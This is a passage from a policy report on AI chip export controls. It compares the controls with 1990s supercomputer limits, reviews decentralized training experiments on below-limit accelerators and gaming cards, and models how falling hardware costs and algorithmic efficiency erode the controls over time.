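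### Relaxed by choice

In the 1990s, officials justified higher limits by saying the computers were widely available and could not be controlled. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) press release, Kessler defended the H200 decision by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," not that BIS could no longer stop them. The administration was still refusing to license Blackwell chips, and it required H200s to pass through an American laboratory, a step that would be impractical for a product sold by thousands of dealers.

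When the performance limit for supercomputers was raised in the 1990s, machines below the new limit no longer needed a license. H200 exports to China still need one, so BIS can refuse the next application without writing a new rule. This makes the H200 relaxation easier to reverse than the 1990s increases, though chips already delivered would remain in China.

The two periods are more alike in how officials set their thresholds. In 2000 they set the computer limit just above the rating of a machine that the industry was about to sell widely. In 2026 they set the H200 policy's ceiling at 21,000 TPP, just above the 20,900 of AMD's competing MI325X. Companies also exploited both sets of rules. Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the 2022 rules, and BIS took a year to restrict it. BIS closed that gap by changing the measure. In the 1990s, the officials who knew that clusters had made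 the limit on single machines ineffective found no better measure.

Gaming cards are the best place to look for a repeat of the 1990s, because companies sell them in large numbers through ordinary shops. Nvidia's top card, the RTX 4090, already had a TPP above 4,800 when it went on sale in October 2022. Its successor, the RTX 5090 of 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, an increase of 27 percent in a little over two years. The supercomputer limit, by contrast, doubled about every thirteen months. If less expensive cards improve as slowly as the top model has, BIS will face much less pressure to raise the 4,800 limit than its predecessors faced from microprocessors.

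## Experiments in combining uncontrolled hardware

In the 1990s, buyers could get around the computer limits by linking machines that did not individually need a license. AI developers can likewise link chips designed to fit under the limits, gaming cards, and accelerators scattered among many owners. As Ansari points out, the export rules rest on the assumption that restricted buyers will not assemble equivalent computing power from weaker chips, but nothing in the rules prevents it. Experiments since 2023 suggest that slow connections are less of an obstacle than the amount of data exchanged would imply. Collecting enough hardware is harder, and the most successful experiments over the internet used the same accelerators that the rules restrict.

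### Why training chips exchange so much data

A language model learns in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, predict each next token (a word or part of a word) and measure the errors. From the errors, they calculate a gradient, which lists how much to change each of the model's weights, or parameters, and then they change the weights.

A large model needs many chips at once. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the main ways of dividing the work:

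- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients after every step, because otherwise the copies would drift apart.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits the multiplications inside each layer of the model. The chips must combine partial results at every layer, so developers usually keep this method within one server, where the links are fastest.
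- **Pipeline parallelism** places successive layers on different chips. Each chip passes its results to the next, and gradients travel back the other way.

Large training runs combine these methods. Meta used all three, plus a fourth for long texts, to train Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. In a conventional data center, the chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

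The gradients of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 140 GB. Moving that much data takes about 0.16 seconds at 900 GB/s, the link speed of an H100, and about 19 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s internet line. The usual averaging method sends roughly twice as much data over each participant's connection, so the real times would be longer. If the arithmetic for one step takes 40 seconds, chips joined by the internet line would then sit idle for 19 minutes, so they would be busy only about 3 percent of the time.

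If the groups exchange data only once every 500 steps, they work for five and a half hours between exchanges, and the 19-minute wait takes up about 5 percent of the time. Each group can also send only the largest 1/64 of its changes, using 14 bits for each, which shrinks the 140 GB to about 1.9 GB and takes 15 seconds to send.

These savings can reduce the model's quality. Copies that train separately for longer drift further apart, and changes that a group holds back reach the others late, so the model may learn less from the same amount of arithmetic.

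### Below-limit chips in one data center

A Chinese company that buys legal chips can put them in one building with a fast network, so it does not need the internet methods. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines one such case, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024. The paper calls it a state-of-the-art open model that did well against Llama 3.1 on several tests. Tencent's documentation said the model was trained on H20s, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 limits.

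The training code shows a conventional data center, with eight chips per server and a network that lets chips read one another's memory directly. The code would also run on A100s and H100s, which Tencent had used for other models, so the evidence that Tencent used H20s is the company's own statement.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the result largely to software. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network to process each token. Tencent also used 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. On an A100, this can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as using 32-bit numbers. A free Microsoft program spread the model and the data structures used to train it over many chips. The researchers conclude that such advances have eroded the American advantage from hardware controls.

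But software that makes an H20 more productive generally also makes an H100 more productive, and American developers use the same methods, so better software does not necessarily narrow their lead. Gupta and colleagues also put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, although its TPP is 15 percent of the H100's. For work limited by arithmetic, a developer would need about 6.7 H20s to replace each H100, or 110,000 to match the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

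The H800's weakness was slow links between chips rather than slow arithmetic. According to Avraham and colleagues, DeepSeek responded by training its V3 model without tensor parallelism and limiting the number of servers that any token could pass through. Buyers with enough below-limit chips can therefore train strong models, though they need more chips if they use the H20 and more engineering if they use the H800.

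### Accelerators joined over the internet

Much of the recent work on training over slow connections builds on Google DeepMind's *DiLoCo* method (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which divided training among eight groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Each group trained alone for 500 steps, then shared the total change in its weights, and all the groups resumed from the same combined model.

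The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their method reached 15.02 with a 150-million-parameter model. Conventional training with the same amount of computing and an exchange after every step reached 15.30. A third approach, taking eight times as many small steps, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

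Adding more groups helped much less. Going from 8 to 64 groups took eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about training frontier models.

Other developers then tried larger models over real internet connections. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes a model of 1.1 billion parameters trained by four workers on different continents. The workers had connections of 127 to 935 Mbit/s and trained for about 67 minutes between exchanges.

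Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) reports that the chips calculated for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for 8.3 minutes, so they were calculating 82 percent of the time. The model answered 32.7 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent. Meta's older LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7 percent.

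Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round of training, and the organizers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Participants did not need advance approval. A program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and discarded poor or copied work.

The resulting model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above LLaMA-2-70B's 65.6 percent. It did somewhat worse on several other tests, but had trained on little more than half as much text. The comparison is imperfect because the two models used different data, but Covenant-72B roughly matched an open model from 2023, nearly three years earlier.

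The reported efficiency is also questionable. Lidin and colleagues say that the chips calculated for 20 minutes in each round and exchanged data for 70 seconds, which would keep them busy 94.5 percent of the time. But with the compression they describe, each participant had to upload about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds at the maximum upload speed they give, 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the changes from 19 others at the maximum of 500 Mbit/s would take about ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds would fit connections eight times as fast, as if the speeds were in megabytes per second rather than megabits. At the stated speeds, the chips would have been busy 60 to 70 percent of the time.

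A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. The underlying paper, *DiLoCoX* (2025), reports a 357-fold increase in training speed on a 1 Gbit/s network. According to the announcement, the baseline was the standard exchange method on similarly slow connections, so the figure does not show that the system approached a data center's speed. Parameter count is also a poor measure of a training run because it leaves out how much text the model learned from. 0G Labs has begun training the model again in public and has promised to release the weights.

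INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used restricted accelerators, so they tested slow connections rather than weak chips. They still matter for export controls because the method lets small collections of chips work together. A participant in Covenant-72B could join with a single eight-chip server, which would not stand out in an ordinary data center. Douillard and colleagues also note that each group can use a different type of chip. A developer with H20s at one site and Chinese accelerators at another could, in principle, use both to train one model.

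### Gaming cards

Gaming cards are easier to buy than accelerators but less suited to training large models. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on a standard H100. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would fill six RTX 4090s, leaving almost no room for gradients and other data needed for training. Douillard and colleagues' method does not solve this problem, because each group of chips still needs enough memory for a full copy of the model.

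The cards also lack fast links. At the RTX 4090's maximum of 64 GB/s, moving 140 GB takes 2.2 seconds, instead of 0.16 seconds over a fast link. Nvidia's drivers add to the delay by stopping gaming cards from reading one another's memory directly. According to Gupta and colleagues, the startup Tiny Corp. published modified RTX 4090 drivers in June 2024 that removed this restriction. Software locks on hardware already sold are therefore a weak form of control.

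Volunteers were pooling consumer hardware well before the current wave of large language models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a run that took them 22 days and would have taken eight V100s more than three months. Their machines therefore did the work of at least 33 V100s.

The best recent test is Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. In total, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at a time. Fifty-five percent of the machines had RTX 4090s or 5090s, and the rest had professional graphics cards or the L40S, a data-center card closely related to one of the professional cards.

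The developers divided the model into seven pipeline stages so each card had to hold only a few layers. At the minimum connection speed of 200 Mbit/s, passing one piece of text between stages would have taken more than three seconds without compression, while a typical card needed less than 0.3 seconds to process it. The developers therefore redesigned the model so its layers exchanged a hundredth as much data. Machines holding the same layers averaged a random 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps without pausing training.

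For the same rated computing power, the network achieved 63 percent of the output of an H100 cluster training a similar model. Its roughly 100 machines, including the company's own, processed about 170,000 tokens a second. At the cluster's efficiency, that would take about 26 H100s, or a little more than three eight-chip servers.

Outside machines could not have run the system alone, because Pluralis's own machines handled the first and last stages, which had 30 percent of the pooled computing power, and some of the work in between. The developers compared the model's progress with that of a reference model trained on a central cluster, and the reference model did slightly better. Both models used the same compression, so the comparison could not measure how much the compression reduced quality. Some of the machines also used RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, which exceed the legal limit for exports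 to China.

TPP overstates how useful a gaming card is for training. The RTX 4090 has a third of the H100's TPP, but only when it adds up results at low precision. In the more accurate mode usually used for training, Nvidia lists it at about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a sixth of the H100's speed. Six of the cards cost about $9,600 at launch prices, compared with $25,000 for one H100, but they draw 2,700 watts instead of 700.

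The power penalty grows when the cards are scattered. At the efficiency of Pluralis-8B, a developer would need nine or ten RTX 4090s to replace one H100. The cards would cost about $15,000 and draw about 4,300 watts, six times as much power as the H100. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost roughly $3,100 a year and cancel the savings on the cards in about three years. The cost of the computers that hold the cards, which these figures exclude, would reduce the savings further.

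A government or large company could instead fill a data center with gaming cards and connect them with a good network. Matching the rated training speed of 50,000 H100s would take about 300,000 RTX 4090s, which would draw 135 megawatts, compared with 35 megawatts for the H100s. A country with plenty of electricity could supply that much power. Gupta and colleagues cite reports that Chinese companies already use RTX 3090s and 4090s for AI, but Pluralis-8B is far too small to show how well 300,000 cards would work together.

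### Reinforcement learning and inference

The runs described so far were pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Machines can generate the attempts separately, so this stage is much easier to spread across distant machines than pretraining.

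Each machine needs a recent copy of the model but sends back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes at four bytes a token. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model are 64 GB and take eight or nine minutes to download over a 1 Gbit/s line. The machines can keep working during the download, because attempts generated with a version of the model that is two to five steps old are still useful.

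Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which coordinated more than 800 machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the machines generating attempts supplied four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. At that ratio, a developer could scatter 80 percent of the computing power such a run needs.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing model that someone else had already pretrained. Although Prime Intellect had unusual experience with scattered training, it trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

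Inference needs even less communication, because separate copies of a finished model can answer different users without exchanging anything. Memory is the main restriction. At 16 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model is too large for an RTX 4090, but at 4 bits it takes up 16 GB and fits. Using fewer bits does not necessarily make a model much worse. Gupta and colleagues cite a test in which cutting the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 16 to 8 bits changed its perplexity by about 0.02 percent.

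Below-limit accelerators suit larger models better than gaming cards do. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. A server with eight H20s has 768 GB of memory, enough to hold them all. The same weights would fill 28 RTX 4090s, which would have to exchange data for every token over much slower links. H20s can therefore run inference for a modest number of users with little or no penalty, while gaming cards are practical mainly for smaller models.

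### How far scattered training can grow

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so these pretraining runs can be compared with frontier models. The frontier figures are approximate and are derived from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Run | Operations | Frontier model for comparison | Frontier model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest DiLoCo test, 2023 | 7 × 10²⁰ | GPT-4 | About 30,000 times |
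| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 6 × 10²² | Llama 3.1 405B | At least 300 times |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | Grok 4 | About 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 3.1 × 10²² | Grok 4 | About 15,000 times |

Grok 4 dates from 2025, so the gaps for the two 2026 runs are probably too small.

Epoch AI found that the largest internet training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But the internet runs started from almost nothing, and Covenant-72B was no larger than the top of the range Epoch AI had reported a few months earlier.

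According to the analysis, bandwidth is a solvable problem, but organizers are unlikely to gather enough computing power. It compares their prospects with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins. At its peak, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the number used to train GPT-4. A more optimistic comparison is the Bitcoin network, which runs on equipment worth about $30 billion. The same amount spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But people would have to spend as much on shared AI training as they have on Bitcoin equipment, and Epoch AI does not expect training on scattered hardware to reach the frontier this decade.

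Coordination also becomes less efficient as more groups take part. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If each further eightfold increase has the same proportional effect, a run with 20 groups needs 1.8 times as much computing as a centralized one, and a run with 10,000 needs six times as much. If prices halve every two years, using these multiples as *k* in the delay formula gives delays of 1.7 and 5.2 years. Nobody has tested the calculation with close to 10,000 groups.

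Large companies are also interested in training across several sites, in their case to get enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes their plans from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run at a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The sites would use an average of more than 800 megawatts each, which would make them easy to find, so this kind of training would not make computing power much harder to track even if it succeeded.

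The experiments put the lower bound of controllability for pretraining far below the frontier. The Pluralis-8B run, at about 3 × 10²² operations, came close to using only hardware that nobody can track. A project as popular as Folding@home could perhaps reach the scale of GPT-4. The gap between the lower bound and the frontier was much smaller in the 1990s, when engineers could build clusters rated well above the legal limit from ordinary parts.

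Training across scattered sites would also help China less than it would help a group that had to hide. Once chips are inside the country, a Chinese company can put them in one data center, where they work more efficiently. Methods for training over slow connections would mainly help it combine sites that lack the power or space for a large cluster, or use chips in other countries. In either case, it still has to obtain the chips, and it needs several times as many H20s or gaming cards as H100s.

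## Falling chip prices and algorithmic efficiency

The gap between leading models and those trained on scattered gaming cards could still close, as the smaller gap of the 1990s did. Each year a dollar buys more computing and a given capability needs less of it, as Goodman and colleagues expected of fixed problems in 1995. But leading developers also increase their training compute about fivefold each year, so the newest capabilities keep moving further beyond what uncontrolled hardware can do.

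### Computing per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 accelerators. For each quarter, Epoch added up the total processing performance (TPP) of every unit sold and divided the sum by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars, so chips that sold in large numbers count the most.

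Performance per dollar grew unevenly, rising only 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation are weak evidence for a forecast, but longer records give similar rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues used launch prices for Nvidia's data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that performance per dollar grew 41 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic, although they left out about a third of the chips because they could not find a price. An older Epoch AI study of a wider range of devices found 30 percent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the average for computing in general at about 50 percent a year over six decades.

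These figures cover only the purchase of the chips. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (Our World in Data, 2025) notes that its series excludes electricity, cooling and buildings. Those costs are highest for a buyer who has to use many weak chips in place of a few strong ones.

The best accelerators have improved almost as fast as the processors that overwhelmed the supercomputer limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's top chip rose 69 percent a year, slightly less than the performance of Intel's desktop processors did in the late 1990s. But the Nvidia chip's price also rose 23 percent a year, and its power consumption 9 percent. Processors in the 1990s improved without comparable increases in price and power, which is why fast computers became common on desks.

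Average figures for accelerators also overstate the improvement in hardware that escapes the controls. The RTX 5090 gaming card has 27 percent more TPP than the RTX 4090 but launched at about $2,000 instead of $1,600, so TPP per dollar rose by less than 2 percent in 27 months.

The H20 can't get faster without crossing the legal limit. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 offered 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H20 in early 2024. By the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 7.3 times as much as the H20. Epoch AI assumed that the H20's price stayed the same, so discounts would narrow the gap. Still, *k*, the extra price a rival pays for computing, grows if the limit stays fixed while the market improves. In the 1990s, officials kept *k* low by raising the limit along with the market. The decision to license H200s had a similar effect, since the GB300 offers only 2.3 times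 as much performance per dollar as the H200.

### Computing per capability

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers cannot observe this improvement directly, so they infer it from models' release dates, test results and training compute, though developers often keep the compute figures secret.

The standard historical estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction of about 2.7 times a year, which later writers usually round to 3. The paper compares how well 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text in standard datasets, and uses a statistical model to separate the effect of more compute from the effect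 of a later date. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes the reinforcement learning that has since improved models' reasoning.

A second study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated how much of the rise in AI capability came from more compute and how much from better software. Few tests cover both old and new models, because a test can no longer separate models once most of them score close to 100 percent. The study therefore used models scored on several tests to put all the tests on one scale of ability. Epoch AI reports that the training compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. Estimates for individual families of models ranged from 2 to 50, and another statistical method gave 20.

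Also in December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He asked how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability once someone has reached it. For each score on an index of ten tests, he drew a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold on an average weighted by his judgment of which lines were most reliable.

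The individual lines showed falls ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and some rested on only two or three models. A commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of training compute, made later models look too efficient. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests. Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they do more of their computing when answering questions, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, the commenter predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold between September 2025 and September 2026. Scher expected about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

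Ho reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He acknowledged that the estimates, including his own, were weak. His earlier work had assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill had shown that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

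| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | Threefold | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| *Rosetta Stone* | Many tests on one scale | Sixfold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Least compute used to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 30,000 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgment of the evidence | Tenfold | 2 to 50 |

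Policy documents use widely different figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, gives 3- to 60-fold.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Ho doubted that changes in design could explain a gain that large and attributed much of it to better training data. Some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the compute that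 went into the larger model.

This makes Scher's rate the more relevant one for denying a rival an existing capability, because the rival can copy a model that already has it. The rate is less relevant to maintaining a lead, since a developer can't distill a model that nobody has built yet.

### Savings that grow with scale

The usual estimates assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. Most of the important gains depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trends to 10²³ operations gives a total saving of more than 20,000-fold.

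The other large gain came from training models on more text relative to their size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that only about 2.6-fold of the 6,930-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023 was independent of scale, or about 9 percent a year. If future improvements follow the same pattern, they will help a company with 100,000 accelerators far more than one with a few hundred gaming cards.

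The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. None of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ operations, so applying the result to 10²³ means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better data, which may help small models as much as large ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for the same effect in models released since late 2022 by checking whether the benefit of extra compute to test scores had grown over time. All the estimates suggested that it had, but none was statistically significant.

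Export controls could change which kinds of algorithmic improvements developers find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. A developer who can't get more chips has a strong reason to look for methods that work well with limited computing power.

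### When uncontrolled hardware catches up

Suppose a capability requires an amount of computing *R*, and uncontrolled hardware can supply only *U*. Better methods reduce the requirement at a continuous rate *r*, and the supply grows at a continuous rate *u*. After *t* years, the requirement is *R*e^(−*rt*) and the supply is *U*e^(*ut*). The two are equal when

*t* = ln(*R*/*U*) / (*r* + *u*)

A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so threefold algorithmic progress a year gives *r* = 1.10, and hardware growth of 49 percent a year gives *u* = 0.40. At these rates, a hundredfold gap would close in ln 100 / (*r* + *u*) = 4.61 / 1.50, or 3.1 years.

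The table shows what the rule gives for a hundredfold gap at several rates of algorithmic progress, assuming frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The last column compares frontier compute with uncontrolled hardware's compute at the moment of crossing.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Years to crossing | Growth of frontier compute by then | Frontier's advantage by then |
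|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.1 | 140-fold | 4,100-fold |
| Sixfold | 2.1 | 30-fold | 1,300-fold |
| Tenfold | 1.7 | 16-fold | 800-fold |
| 16-fold | 1.5 | 10-fold | 600-fold |

The choice of hardware series has little effect on when the first crossing comes. With Del Sozzo's 41 percent, it comes after 3.2 years, by which time frontier compute has grown about 170-fold. Algorithmic gains affect the timing much more. If only the gains that don't depend on scale were available, the crossing would take 9.4 years.

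In every row, uncontrolled hardware catches up with today's capability while falling further behind the frontier. This is the main difference from the 1990s, when most of the important military problems stayed the same size and ordinary computers became powerful enough to solve them one by one.

The rule also applies to hardware that people have already assembled. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 15,000 times as much compute to train as Pluralis-8B, the model trained mainly on gaming cards. The performance per dollar of those cards is barely improving, so *u* is close to zero. A network of the same size could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in about 2034 with threefold algorithmic progress a year, in late 2030 with sixfold, or in 2029 with tenfold. A much larger network could do it sooner, but the dates would be later if the algorithmic gains depend on scale.

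*The Closing Window* describes a more extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Controls based on computing power would then probably be infeasible. An RTX 4090 running for a year at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/240,000 of the number used to train Grok 4. Counting from Grok 4's release, closing that gap would take 11 years if progress were threefold a year and 5.4 years if it were tenfold, provided the model could fit in the card's memory. Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would need, so these dates are only illustrative.

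The frontier's growth is also uncertain. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion run would cost $150 billion in four years, which few companies could afford. Growth has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If spending levels off, the frontier will advance more slowly, and the figures in the last column of the table will shrink.

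### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why efficiency can spread old capabilities and preserve a lead at the same time. As efficiency improves, more people can afford a model of a given performance (the access effect), and everyone can train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect).

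Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers who spend different amounts. As efficiency improves, the biggest spender is the first to reach a new capability. By the time the middle one reaches it, the biggest has moved on to something better. The smallest may eventually reach it too. Large developers are therefore likely to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. They conclude that governments should plan for that spread as well as monitor the largest developers.

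A better method helps both restricted and unrestricted laboratories, just as software that speeds up both H20s and H100s does. A method kept secret, however, would favor the laboratory that found it.

But a permanent advantage in compute is worth little if extra compute eventually stops improving models much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. Their "meek" models are those trained on a limited budget. Language models improve by reducing their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, and each further reduction takes far more compute than the last. The difference in loss between a large developer and a small one is

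*A* × *C*ₛ^(−α) − *A* × *C*ₗ^(−α)

where *C*ₛ and *C*ₗ are the small and large developers' compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and *A* and α are constants. Part of the loss can never be removed, and the formula leaves it out. As both amounts of compute grow, both terms approach zero, and so does the difference, even if the large developer's compute grows much faster.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the first paper by a group that includes all three of its authors, uses figures that imply halving the loss takes about 90 times as much compute, so α is about 0.15. Suppose two developers start level, the large one's raw compute grows fivefold a year, the small one's grows 49 percent, and algorithms improve threefold a year for both. The difference in loss then widens for a little over three years before it starts to shrink, and after ten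 years it is still about two-fifths of its peak. An export control could therefore matter for a decade even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the long run.

The follow-up paper also limits the original claim, because a smaller difference in loss doesn't always mean a smaller difference in what models can do. Fogelson and colleagues prove that two developers converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly. On a measure with no upper limit, they converge only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

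Whether a cheap model will eventually be good enough at a skill can depend on how the skill is used. A programmer who checks a model's work every few hours wants it to succeed on tasks of that length, and since its success rate can't exceed 100 percent, a cheap model will eventually be good enough. Similarly, chess engines keep improving, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Another programmer may want to hand over the longest possible task, and a model trained with more compute may always be better for that.

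Fogelson and colleagues conclude that where performance has a useful upper limit, restricting compute only delays a rival, as long as the rival's own hardware and algorithms keep improving. Where more performance is always useful, restrictions can maintain a gap. Helping a novice through a fixed laboratory procedure is closer to the first case. Cyberattacks against a defender whose tools are also improving are closer to the second, because success depends on being better than the opponent. A slight advantage can be enough to win such a contest, so even a shrinking gap may be worth keeping.

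### Running models without training them

A government that wants to deny a capability also has to consider people who run existing models without training their own. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. A copy of the underlying analysis kept by Longterm Wiki gives the delay as 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI compared the best models of all sizes with the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, on four measures of performance. It warned that developers of small models often tune them to particular tests, so the delay in practical use may be somewhat longer.

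This is much sooner than the crossing dates for training because someone else has already done the training, usually on a large cluster. Larger open-weight models are even closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and its *Data Insights* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Chip controls can do little to lengthen either gap as long as developers keep publishing weights. If they stopped, a restricted country would have to train its own models or steal someone else's.

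One copy of a model on one card is enough for a criminal or a small team, but a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy or armed forces needs far more. An H20 can serve about 37 users at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so a million simultaneous users would need at least 27,000 H20s, even with a model small enough to fit on one chip. Agents, which work through long, multi-step tasks, use much more computing per user than chatbots do.

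These costs are also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. After removing the effects of competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, it estimated that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year. At that rate, the million users who need 27,000 H20s today would need about 1,000 in three years for the same quality.

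Cheaper arithmetic alone would not achieve this, because text generation depends heavily on memory speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar rose only about 8 percent a year, compared with 41 percent for 16-bit arithmetic. Designers have found ways around this problem, at least in the newest systems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and the links between chips, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Buyers restricted to older chips would miss whatever part of that gain comes from new hardware.

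### Denial, delay and lead

Controls delay a rival's capabilities by much less than they delay its computing, because the computing needed for a given capability falls each year while hardware gets cheaper. The earlier formula, *T* × log₂ *k*, or equivalently ln *k* / *u*, gives the delay in reaching a given amount of computing. The delay in reaching a given capability is only ln *k* / (*r* + *u*).

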